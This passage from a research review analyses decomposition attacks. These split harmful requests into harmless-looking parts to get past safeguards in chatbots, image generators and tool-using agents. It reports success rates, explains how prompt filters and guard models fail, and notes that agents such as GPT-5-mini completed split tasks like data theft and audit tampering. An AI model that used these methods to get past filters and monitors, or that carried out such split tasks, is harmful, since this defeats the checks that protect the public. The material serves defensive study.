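Qwen, the attacking model, often failed to make the parts look harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%, and both refused the rest. A provider that counts refusals could treat repeated ones as a sign of an attack.

Jailbreaks did better than decomposition on several models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro the best jailbreaks reached 88.7%, against 82.0% for the improved decomposition attack. Jailbreaks also led on o3-mini and, narrowly, on both Claude models. (The paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a win for decomposition, but its own table gives 46.7% for one jailbreak and 46.0% for decomposition, effectively a tie.) Dividing a question can reduce accuracy, because the strong model never receives the real question and the weak model has to do the final reasoning. Accuracy fell when the researchers divided ordinary WMDP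 questions, which the strong model would have answered anyway. Decomposition should therefore be worth using only when the strong model won't answer the whole question. The results fit this, since decomposition had its clearest lead on GPT-5, which refused almost everything and resisted the jailbreaks too. If other models become as hard to jailbreak, decomposition is likely to matter more.

The test used only fifty questions, so the choice of questions alone could move a score by about 7 points either way (one standard error for a score near 50%). The paper's error margins are mostly between 2 and 3 points, but they seem to reflect repeated runs on the same questions. GPT-5's result holds up despite this uncertainty, but most of the close comparisons in the table are uninformative. The limit of 12 calls also restricts the jailbreaks, which often improve with more attempts.

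The multiple-choice format gave the weak model help that a real attacker would lack. The model could see the four options while it wrote the parts, so it could ask about each in turn. Someone working on an actual project has no such list and has to produce a result instead of recognising one. On the other hand, a real attacker can ask follow-up questions for weeks. It is hard to say which difference matters more, and this test doesn't measure it.

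*Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that splits a harmful request into parts within one conversation, with success "often exceeding 90%". The paper counts an attempt as successful if the model generates prohibited content. That is a fair test of a model's safeguards, but it doesn't measure misuse uplift, because a weak model with no safeguards might have produced the same content without help.

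### What retraining a prompt filter buys

Llama Guard 3's low scores in Brown and colleagues' test partly reflect how the researchers labeled the prompts. They called a prompt unsafe if it came from one of their refused questions and safe if it came from WMDP, regardless of what the prompt contained. When the weak model produces the same part from a question of each kind, that part is labeled both safe and unsafe, and no filter can match both labels.

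The obvious remedy is to train the filter on examples of the attack. The researchers did this by retraining Llama Guard on a fifth of the prompts, both safe and unsafe. They report that these experiments took about 100 hours on a single machine with Nvidia A100 chips, which is very little computing for a large provider.

| Filter | AUC on parts | AUC on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
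| Llama Guard 3 after retraining | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Retraining helped a good deal with both, but the conditions were about as favourable to the defender as possible, because the same model, Qwen, wrote both the training and test attacks from the same sets of questions. An attacker who divides tasks with a different model, or by hand, would send prompts that look less like the training examples, and the gain would probably be smaller.

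Even with those advantages, the filter remained much worse on parts than on jailbreaks, probably because a jailbreak has to contain both the forbidden request and something to disguise it. A filter can learn to recognise both from more examples, but many parts contain neither. If a filter caught every recognisable unsafe prompt and could only guess about those that look exactly like safe ones, its AUC would be 1 − u/2, where u is the share of unsafe prompts it had to guess about. An AUC of 0.76 on parts would then mean that 48% of the unsafe parts were indistinguishable from safe ones, and 0.89 on jailbreaks would mean 22%. Real filters also make mistakes on recognisable prompts, so the true shares may well be lower.

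The same pattern appeared inside a language model. In a plot of Llama 3 8B's internal activations, arranged so that similar prompts lay close together, the jailbreaks fell near the refused questions and most of the parts fell near the permitted ones. Dividing a question into more parts moved the parts further towards the permitted side. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 as the strong model, using more parts also made the attack more accurate. The attacker apparently doesn't have to sacrifice effectiveness to avoid detection, at least until the number of parts becomes inconvenient.

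When one prompt in ten was unsafe and the threshold was set to catch 90% of the unsafe parts, only 15.6% of the filter's flags were correct. This implies that the filter flagged about 54% of the safe prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, 100 are unsafe and the filter flags 90 of them. If those 90 are 15.6% of all flags, there are about 577 flags, and 487 of them fall on the 900 safe prompts. To catch 99% of the unsafe parts, the filter had to flag nearly everything.

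These false alarm rates would not hold for all users, because the safe prompts in this test were also about hazardous biology and computer security. If they did, the filter could not be used in a product. Most chatbot users ask about things like recipes or spreadsheets, and a filter can clear those requests by topic alone. The false alarms would fall on biology students, clinicians and security staff, whose questions resemble the parts of a split request. Flagging half of their questions would in effect block them from the subject. Some providers accept this for a narrow field. Retraining reduces the tradeoff but does not remove it.

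### A 2026 test with newer models

The most recent large test is Microsoft's *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which uses GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok-4.3 as the strong models. In this version of the attack, the weak model works on the task step by step instead of dividing it all in advance, and consults the strong model in a new conversation each time it gets stuck. For the weak models, the researchers used four open models with 12 to 31 billion parameters, after removing their tendency to refuse.

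The computer security experiments used two benchmarks with 43 usable tasks each. CyBench consists of competition exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses known vulnerabilities in real software and checks automatically whether an attack works. A task was usable only if the strong model could solve it but refused it under a stricter policy that the researchers wrote, and the weak model failed it in three attempts with the same software support but no outside help. The table shows how many of those tasks the weak model then solved with help, again in up to three attempts.

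| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The stricter policy produced all the refusals that make these tasks count. It was a set of written instructions that the strong model received before and after every request, whole or divided. With only the companies' own safeguards in place, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 25, so a real attacker could have submitted those tasks whole. The security results show that dividing a task gets around a policy the model otherwise follows, but not that it defeats the filters OpenAI or Anthropic run.

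Luck may also account for some of the recovered tasks. A weak model with a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail three times in a row about half the time. Given three more attempts, it will succeed about half the time without help. The researchers ran only the assisted version on the selected tasks, so they can't separate such cases from real uplift. Luck can't fully explain the result for Gemma 4 31B, which recovered more than half of its CyBench tasks, but it could shift the percentages considerably in sets of nine or 14 tasks.

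The biology test did involve a deployed prompt filter. An expert in biological risks wrote tasks and marking schemes for eight steps of a hypothetical attack, and Grok-4.3 marked each answer out of 100. Gemma 4 31B was the weak model throughout. Each average score covers 200 answers.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 asked directly | 0.0 |
| Grok-4.3 asked directly | 26.0 |
| Gemma alone | 62.3 |
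| Gemma with supporting software | 75.3 |
| Gemma with the software and GPT-5.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemma with the software and Grok-4.3 | 83.1 |

OpenAI's filters and GPT-5.5's own refusals stopped all the direct requests. But divided requests to GPT-5.5 helped the weak model as much as those to Grok-4.3, which has no comparably strict filter on biology prompts. This is the closest the study comes to testing a commercial prompt filter, and the filter made no visible difference to the average. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in many ways besides their filters, and both were working under the researchers' added policy.

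OpenAI's classifiers blocked some of the parts, and Russinovich and colleagues found that the steps with the most blocked requests tended to show the smallest gains. Those were mostly the late steps, where the purpose of a request is easier to see. The filter can't be the only reason for the small gains, because the gains from Grok-4.3 were also small in the late steps.

The supporting software added 13 points, more than the 7.8 added by the strong model. The software gave the weak model instructions for breaking down the task and information about the marking scheme, neither of which taught it any biology. An answer that covers more of the marking scheme gets a higher mark, but it isn't clear that it would be more useful in a laboratory. Russinovich and colleagues warn against reading the scores as operational success. Another weakness is that Grok-4.3 marked work it had helped to produce,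 though the equal score for GPT-5.5 gives no sign of favouritism.

### How good the attacker has to be

The compositional argument assumed a user who already knows how the pieces fit together. In these experiments a model had to work that out, and the weaker models were bad at it. With GPT-5.5 to consult, Gemma 4 31B recovered 57% of its CyBench tasks and Gemma 4 12B only 10%. The two models had different sets of tasks, but the smaller model's set was easier because it included tasks the larger one could solve unaided. Every task that the smaller model recovered with help, on either benchmark, was one the larger model had solved by itself. An attacker using the smaller model would therefore have gained more by switching to the larger one than by consulting GPT-5.5.

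The size of the weak model only partly explains how much it recovers. Muse Glimmer 30B is almost as large as the bigger Gemma but recovered nothing on BountyBench. Russinovich and colleagues compared the two on one task. Gemma looked at the files, consulted the strong model three times about three specific obstacles, tested each answer and finished the task. Muse failed in all three of its attempts, during which it consulted Opus 4.8 66 times and got 19 explicit refusals. It kept asking Opus to read files that only Muse could open, and it asked again about facts it had already been given. Such an attacker is also easier to notice if someone connects its requests.

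Splitting a task badly can work less well than not splitting it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* compares ways of using GPT-5.2 to solve 12 tasks that the open model gpt-oss-120b could not solve at all. When gpt-oss-120b passed each task whole to GPT-5.2, the pair solved 42%. They solved 28% when gpt-oss-120b divided the task at the start and followed that fixed plan, and 64% when it chose each part after reading the last answer. GPT-5.2 solved 44% when asked directly. With only 12 tasks the percentages are rough, but the order makes sense, because someone who divides a task in advance has to guess where the difficulties will be.

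Training can improve a small model's skill at dividing tasks. Brown and colleagues improved Qwen's divisions by training it only on harmless exam questions, and this helped against six of their seven strong models once they also allowed more parts. The training made no real difference to Qwen's score when it worked without a strong model, so Qwen had become better at asking without learning more biology. A company can hardly prevent this kind of training, since the examples contain nothing harmful. People may also divide tasks better than a small model does, but none of these experiments measured how well a human attacker would do it or how long it would take.

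A very capable attacker has less to gain from help than a weak one. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with larger open models in place of Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen2.5 72B answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3 235B answered 73% either way. Qwen3's lack of improvement should be treated with some caution, because a Qwen3 model was one of the three whose agreement had decided the correct answers, which may have raised Qwen3 235B's scores. Help from Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points to Qwen3 235B's score, so the model had room to improve. GPT-5's readiness to refuse parts may explain why its help made no difference.

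## Experiments on image generators and models that read images

In the text experiments, a weak model under the attacker's control combined the answers. An image generator usually combines the parts itself. A user may describe a forbidden scene through harmless details or build it up over several edits, but the provider's system draws the result, so the provider can inspect the complete harmful picture before the user receives it.

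### Where an image system can check a request

Checking the wording of the prompt takes the least computation. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) describes how prompt filters developed from lists of banned words to small classifiers and then to language models. Some filters use the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and the filter learns a boundary between safe and unsafe ones. Attackers used to cross that boundary by replacing a sensitive word with a nonsense string that had a similar embedding, so newer filters also reject prompts that make no sense.

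A classifier run on the finished picture is an output filter for images. The provider has to generate the picture before checking it, and Deng and Chen note that analysing a picture costs more and takes longer than analysing text.

Providers can check both the request and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that screen the request and a separate reasoning model that checks any uploaded images and then the finished image.

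### A forbidden scene in harmless details

Deng and Chen tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney V6, so their success rates are for older models. They wrote 100 prompts for violent, bloody, criminal, discriminatory or sexual pictures, and the services refused all of them. Language models then rewrote each prompt as a description of separate visual elements, such as the people, their clothing and the background.

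When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, 74.8% of the new versions got past DALL-E 3's filter. The rate for Midjourney was 64%, based on only 25 prompts. With the smaller Qwen-14B as the rewriter, the rate on DALL-E 3 was 46.8%. The paper also reports a 98% rate for reused prompts, but the researchers had picked these from earlier successes, so that figure shows that a prompt that has worked once tends to work again.

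Success in this test meant only that the filter let the prompt through. Deng and Chen also used embeddings to compare the pictures with the original prompts. Pictures from the reused prompts matched about as well as ordinary pictures match ordinary prompts. This suggests that the rewritten prompts preserved the scene, but it doesn't measure how harmful the pictures were.

The filter received the whole description in one prompt and still failed to recognise the scene. The compositional argument doesn't cover this case, and a better filter could in principle succeed. The researchers tried summarising the prompts before the check, but more than 95% still passed. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) attributes the failure to safeguards that look for prohibited concepts, when the harm may lie in the relation between permitted ones.

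### A picture changed over several edits

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, spread each request over a conversation. They tested four models through their public websites, with their normal safeguards, using 150 requests that all four refused when asked directly. An attempt succeeded if the service did not refuse and human annotators judged the picture harmful, a stricter test than Deng and Chen's. With two steps, 62.3% of attempts succeeded on GPT-4o, 54.8% on GPT-4V, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

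The paper reports success rates of at least 60% for this attack and at most 14% for ordinary jailbreaks, but the comparison favours the attack. Each request had about seven edit sequences, and the paper apparently counts the request as a success if any of them worked, whereas each jailbreak was tried in only one wording. About four fifths of the test also involved pictures of written slogans, and having a model reassemble a forbidden sentence is closer to payload splitting than to a decomposition attack.

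The steps share a conversation, so the model has the information it needs to recognise the result. Wang and colleagues took 40 sequences that had worked on all four services and added an instruction to decide first whether the picture would be safe. The instruction stopped 94% of the sequences on average. An instruction only to describe the picture beforehand stopped 26%, and almost none on the two GPT models. The researchers didn't measure how many acceptable edits the safety instruction would also stop.

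*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the intended picture the same and changing how the request arrives. The researchers sent each system a text request, a request to edit one picture, a request to combine two pictures, and a series of four steps. They wrote each input to look harmless on its own. Three AI models judged the results, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings. The table gives the percentage of outputs judged harmful for the two commercial systems and the three open models that support all four tasks.

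| System | One text request | One edit | Two pictures combined | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 |

Four-step editing raised the harmful share by about 5 points for GPT-5 and 10 for Gemini, but lowered it for all three open models. This is probably because the open models have no filter to get past, so extra steps only give them more chances to get the picture wrong. If the commercial models make similar mistakes, their filters let through more of the split requests than the small increases suggest. Every refusal of a picture request came from the surrounding system, as an error or an empty reply, rather than from the model declining in words, so the results reflect deployed filters.

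### An acceptable picture with acceptable text

Harm can also depend on a picture and a text together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) tested 15 models that read a picture and answer in writing. In one example, the picture shows the view from a rooftop and the user asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. Together they suggest that the user may be considering suicide, so a cheerful answer could be dangerous. A filter that checks the picture and the text separately would have difficulty detecting this risk, and it would have the same difficulty with an attacker who deliberately split a harmful request between the two.

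Microsoft's Azure filter rated about 95% of these inputs safe, and Google's Gemini filter about 96%. The researchers had chosen inputs that were harmless separately, so these figures mainly confirm that they built the test as intended. The human ratings of the models' answers are more informative, though also dated now. Judges rated only 53.3% of the answers from GPT-4V, the best model, as safe, and the median for the others was 23.7%. *SafeMT* (2025), a test of 17 image-reading models, reports that attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns rose.

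Image editors miss harmful combinations partly because their safeguards respond mostly to words. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several editors on 5,940 requests that were not split into parts. Google's Gemini 2.5 editor refused 87.1% of the requests with harmful instructions, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 mini refused 81.6%. When the picture was harmful but the instruction was neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. Yang and colleagues concede that refusing such an edit is not always right. But when the instruction was harmful, having a harmful picture as well changed the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point.

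In the same study, the Gemini editor blocked 14.0% of acceptable edits and OpenAI's blocked 11.5%. Many of the pictures touched on sensitive themes, and the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7% on ordinary photographs.

Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, tested newer image editors on requests divided between text and pictures. In each of their 766 cases, the text only identifies something in the user's picture, and a second picture conveys the change. They also tested versions with the whole instruction in words and versions with the whole instruction in the picture. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful edit of the intended kind, as judged by an AI model that agreed closely with human judges.

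| Editor | Whole request in words | Whole request in a picture | Split between text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 16.0 | 55.1 | 62.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.1 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 50.2 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro | 43.2 | 61.4 | 62.0 |

Most of the increase came from moving the instruction out of the text. Splitting it as well added 7 points for GPT Image 2, 10 for Nano Banana Pro and less than 1 for the other two models.

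When the researchers sent GPT Image 2 the second picture without the text, it produced harmful edits in 51.6% of cases, compared with 8.5% for the text without the second picture. The text is a convincing example of a harmless part, but the second picture often contains most of the harm, and a filter that was better at analyzing pictures might catch it without the text.

Ye and colleagues also tested defences that work before the edit. One extracts any words in the pictures and passes them to a text filter. It stopped 78.2% of requests when the picture contained a written instruction, but only 4.1% of split requests, whose second picture used images instead of words. An existing defence, introspection, has a model reason about safety before editing. In their version, the model first works out what the edit would change, how, and into what. The next table compares introspection with their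 version on harmful split requests and on 100 acceptable requests of the same form.

| Defence | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing introspection, strict rule | 68.4% | 56% |
| Existing introspection, relaxed rule | 48.7% | 45% |
| New version, strict rule | 93.1% | 89% |
| New version, relaxed rule | 66.8% | 40% |

With the strict rule, the new version refused nearly everything, so its recall of 93.1% is weak evidence that it can recognise harm. With the relaxed rule, it distinguished harmful from acceptable requests better but still refused two in five acceptable ones. Few ordinary users would split a request between text and a second picture, so these rates don't apply to normal traffic.

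General guard models that read several media also make mistakes. The larger version of *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) averaged an F1 score of 70.6% at detecting harmful responses in its image tests, which did not use split requests. F1 combines the share of harmful responses that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

### How well checks on finished pictures work

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by generating 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an AI grader marked 685 of them as violations. The check on the finished picture caught 598 of these (87.3%), the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2%), and the two together caught 658 (96.1%). The prompt filter was still well worth having because it caught 60 of the 87 violations that the picture check missed.

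The product also has a mode that reasons before drawing. It produced fewer violations, but they were harder to catch. Recall was 76.9% for the picture check, 47.8% for the prompt filter and 87.5% for the two combined.

None of these prompts was a split request. If splitting made the prompt filter useless and left the picture check unaffected, the system would miss 12.7% of violations instead of 3.9% in the ordinary mode, and 23.1% instead of 12.5% in the reasoning mode. The picture check would still stop most harmful pictures. With text, an output check can't back up the prompt filter in this way when each answer is harmless.

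OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a new check that analyses uploaded pictures and the prompt together, which is the obvious response to split edits. On another set of hostile prompts, the two new models showed the user an unsafe picture 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, against 1.64% for Images 2.0. The differences are not statistically significant, and the card doesn't report results for split requests separately.

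Detection works best when the harm is visible. For the stronger of the two new models, the safeguards missed about one of 173 unsafe sexual pictures, but seven of 32 that depicted or assisted wrongdoing, judging by the card's percentages. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT Image 2. It made harmful edits in only 3% of cases involving nonconsensual intimate pictures and 2% of those involving hate or extremism, but in 87% of cases involving falsified records and 78% of those involving fabricated visual evidence of events. A forged certificate looks like a real one, so a classifier would need facts that are not in the finished picture to identify the forgery, though comparing the picture with the original upload could help.

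This also helps to explain why OpenAI reports that 99.1% of its hostile prompts to Images 2.0 ended safely, while Ye and colleagues got harmful edits from 62.1% of theirs. Half of Ye and colleagues' cases involve medical misinformation, fabricated evidence or falsified records, and they define harm differently from OpenAI.

Neither of these system cards gives a false-positive rate, the share of acceptable pictures that the checks block. Yang and colleagues measured such rates for acceptable edits, but only for each system's safeguards as a whole, so the effect of checking finished pictures can't be separated out.

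### When the user finishes the picture elsewhere

The provider can't make this check if the last step runs on someone else's computer. Jones and colleagues, who combined models to write insecure code, also combined them to make harmful pictures. According to Wang and colleagues, a capable commercial model made a harmless picture, and a local model without safety training edited it into a harmful one. A classifier at the commercial provider would correctly pass the harmless picture.

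*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) studies sets of pictures that are each benign but harmful in combination. Someone could generate the pictures in separate conversations and post them side by side, without using a second model. The website that hosts them could inspect the whole set, but the company that generated them would have to link the requests before it could do the same.

How much an attacker gains from using the commercial model is less clear for pictures than for the hard biology questions in the text experiments. In Ye and colleagues' test, the open editor FLUX.2 klein, which ran without safeguards, made harmful edits in 74.9% of cases, compared with 62.1% for GPT Image 2. An attacker could therefore make many of these edits with the open model and avoid filters entirely. A commercial model may still produce more convincing pictures, but the test measured only whether each edit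 was valid and harmful.

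## Experiments on agents that use tools

An agent works on files, databases and messages, and its changes remain when the next request arrives. Suppose a manager asks an agent on Monday to save a list of overdue invoices, then opens a new session on Tuesday and asks it to send a reminder to everyone on the list. The agent can do this without any record of Monday's request because the list is saved in a file. A decomposition attack can work the same way, so the attacker doesn't need a weak model to combine the pieces or an agent that remembers the earlier requests.

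The provider also loses the check that works best for images, which is inspecting the final result. An attack through an agent ends in an altered database or a sent message, usually inside a customer's systems, and the provider may see only the actions that pass through each session. The customer can inspect the result, but only after the database has been altered or the message sent.

### DecompBench

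*Hidden in Plain Sight* tests this situation with a benchmark called DecompBench. Its researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that an earlier test had taken harmful tasks written for other purposes and split them up afterwards. Some of those tasks don't divide cleanly, and their parts may still be openly harmful. The researchers therefore wrote tasks meant for division from the start, under four criteria:

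- The whole task is harmful.
- It requires a sequence of steps that depend on one another, so no single action completes it.
- Each part is harmless on its own, and completing all the parts achieves the harmful goal.
- The whole task is too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

The researchers listed 335 ordinary actions that an agent could take in a simulated company's software, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack outlines by hand. A program filled in the outlines with specific actions, GPT-4o turned the results into task descriptions, and the researchers checked the descriptions. This produced 253 tasks in eight categories: data theft, destruction of data or systems, tampering with audits and evidence, harassment of individuals, unauthorised access, financial crime, social engineering (manipulating people into helping), and attacks on code. Audit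 tampering and financial crime make up almost half of the tasks.

Each agent received every task both whole and split into parts that GPT-4o had written in advance. The researchers cleared the conversation history after each part to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time, but they kept the agent's changes to files and databases. They cite the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code as a real case of attackers dividing their work across many interactions.

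A task counted as a full success only if it passed every check, such as whether a particular row had appeared in a database. About three quarters of the checks used only fixed rules, and GPT-4o judged the rest at least in part. A task split into parts counted as refused if the agent refused any part. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks for six of the seven agents.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Full success, whole | Full success, divided |
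|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |

The seventh agent, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, had weaker safeguards. It refused 23.8% of whole tasks and 1.8% of divided ones, and its rate of full success rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

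Dividing the tasks made them easier to complete as well as less likely to be refused. GPT-5-mini accepted about 12% of the whole tasks but completed none of them. The descriptions of whole tasks stated only the desired end result, while the parts laid out a sequence of steps, so GPT-4o had in effect given the agent a plan. The rise in success reflects both effects, so the refusal rates are a better measure of how dividing the tasks affected the safeguards.

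To test the fourth criterion, the researchers gave the undivided tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified not to refuse requests. It refused none of them, but it also completed none. The researchers didn't test it on the divided tasks, so the experiment can't show how much of the success on those tasks required a strong model. Qwen3-Coder, which anyone can download, is a stronger baseline. An attacker already using it on divided tasks would raise their success rate by about 36 percentage points by switching to GPT-5-mini, and by about 11 by switching to Claude Opus 5.

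When an agent fell short of full success on a divided task, it had usually made a mistake. Refusals caused 12% to 32% of the shortfalls for the six agents in the table, and 3% for Qwen3-Coder. The rest came from execution errors, such as malformed commands, wrong values and tables the agent couldn't find. Of GPT-5-mini's 198 failures of this kind, 57% first went wrong in the last third of the sequence, when much of the work was already done. An attacker can retry after a mistake, so these failures offer little protection.

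The newer and more capable agents had fewer full successes than the small ones, partly because of overthinking, which is the paper's explanation, and partly because they refused more often. Extra refusals account for 11 of the 20 points between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for about a third of the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5. The larger models ran only once, but the differences in refusals are too big to be noise. The newer safeguards therefore seem to catch more of these attacks, though they still miss more than four in five.

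### Six chances to raise a flag

Those refusals came from the agents. The researchers also gave all 1,522 parts, one at a time and without context, to three guard models, which are separate classifiers of the kind that companies use as prompt filters. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the parts benign, Granite Guardian 4.1 labelled 97.0% benign, and Qwen3Guard labelled 96.5% benign.

Even a 3% flag rate can matter, because an attacker has to get about six parts through. If each part had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, at least one would be flagged about 17% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶). If every flag ended the attack, GPT-5-mini's success rate would fall from 68% to about 57%. A real attacker would probably reword the flagged part and try again.

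The independence assumption is doubtful because the parts of one task share a subject and much of their vocabulary, and the same model wrote them. A filter that flags one part is therefore more likely to flag another from the same task. Three per cent of 1,522 parts is about 46. If each flagged part belonged to a different task, 46 of the 253 tasks, or 18%, would contain one. If the flagged parts were concentrated with six in each affected task, only about eight tasks, or 3%, would contain any. The estimate of 17% is therefore close to the most that a 3% flag rate could produce, and the true figure could be much lower.

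A provider also can't assume that a filter and the model's own refusals fail independently. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested guard models on undivided harmful requests. On one set, under the conditions where the model was most willing to answer, Llama Guard 3 flagged 22% of the requests the model refused and 2% of those it answered. Another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 75% and 57%. A part of a split request that gets past the model may well be more likely than average to get past the filter.

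As with any filter, flags mean little if honest requests draw them just as often, and published rates vary widely:

- Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of harmless content in a test reported in *Exstill* (2026), compared with 2.7% of DecompBench's parts. On those numbers a flag would be weak evidence of innocence.
- Granite Guardian 4.1 averaged under 1% on the nominally benign datasets in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), so its flags on the parts may carry some information.
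- The filters introduced in *PGuard* (2026) intercepted between 3.7% and 5.1% of real benign text requests on average.
- A version of Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts, or 1.8%, in *HE-Guardrail* (2026).

The test material probably explains much of the spread, since some of these sets include harmless requests chosen because they look dangerous. *Hidden in Plain Sight* does not report how often honest employees' requests to the same agents in the same software are flagged, which would be the useful comparison. If that rate were 1%, about 6% of employees who sent six requests would draw at least one flag, compared with 17% of attackers. A flag would then roughly triple the odds that a user is an attacker, which is little help when attackers are rare.

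### How to show that a part is harmless

Using these flag rates as evidence about filters is partly circular. The third criterion requires every part to be harmless, and the guards' verdicts are the main evidence that the parts meet it. GPT-4o was meant to write parts that would look harmless, so a low flag rate partly confirms that it succeeded. The same 97% cannot establish both that the parts are harmless and that filters fail to recognise harmful ones.

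The researchers did not use the three guards to write or divide the tasks, and they reported results for every part, including the flagged ones. One person also labeled 150 randomly chosen parts and agreed with the guards between 94.7% and 98.7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the guards were accurate, because a person who called every part benign would have agreed with them about 97% of the time. The labels do show that someone reading the parts found few of them harmful.

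A harmlessly worded part can also lead to a harmful action. The guards judged only the text of each part, whereas the agent also reads the files and records the part leads it to. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) sort multi-request attacks on agents into "decomposition", in which the task breaks into pieces that each appear benign, and "addition", in which the harmful task stays whole and extra requests conceal it. DecompBench's decomposer adapts two of their methods, both of which are addition. Some of its parts may therefore request harmful actions in harmless words, which is closer to payload splitting than to the attack in the compositional argument.

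A prompt filter that reads only the wording will miss both kinds. A safeguard that checks what the agent is about to do may catch a concealed harmful action but is much less likely to catch a harmless one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that an agent working through a divided task typically does something harmful, such as obtaining credentials, several requests before the goal is complete, which would give a defender an earlier chance to act. Simple rules may not be enough to take that chance. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that compares each tool call with handwritten rules. It did not react to Li and colleagues' attacks, because each call can satisfy its rule.

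The best evidence that a part is harmless would be that honest people send the same request for ordinary reasons. The compositional argument relies on this assumption, but neither agent study compares its parts with requests from honest people.

### Harm spread over one conversation

Li and colleagues ran their own attacks in a single continuing conversation, so the agent could read every earlier request. Most of their 365 harmful tasks came from existing benchmarks, and the tasks involved a file system, a web browser, a command line, a database or the note-taking service Notion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each task into a sequence of two to seven requests, averaging 3.2. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had completed the task. In a sample of runs that GPT-4.1 had marked as complete, human judges agreed with it about 94% of the time.

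The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by six models, all released in 2025. Its last column shows the result with ToolShield, a defence that the same paper introduces.

| Agent | Whole task | Several requests | Several requests, with ToolShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 39.7 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55.1 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| Seed 1.6 | 63.3 | 73.2 | 35.6 |
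| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5 | 78.9 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.2 | 84.9 | 55.1 |

Spreading a task over several requests raised completion by 16 points on average. The agents had all the information they needed to recognise the harm but often did not use it. Only 30.4% of the sequences are decomposition in the strict sense, but this seems to have little effect on the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69% of the strict decomposition sequences and 73% of the others, a difference within the margin of error.

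Splitting tasks had a much smaller effect in Li and colleagues' study than in DecompBench, mainly because the agents already completed many of the whole tasks. The Carnegie Mellon researchers ran three of their agents on Li and colleagues' tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 54.5% of these tasks when they were given whole and 19.5% when they were split across several requests, compared with 90.4% and 6.2% on DecompBench. The researchers suggest that the results differ because DecompBench's parts are more benign. That is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in subject matter and number of parts, and neither study ran the same parts with and without the earlier conversation.

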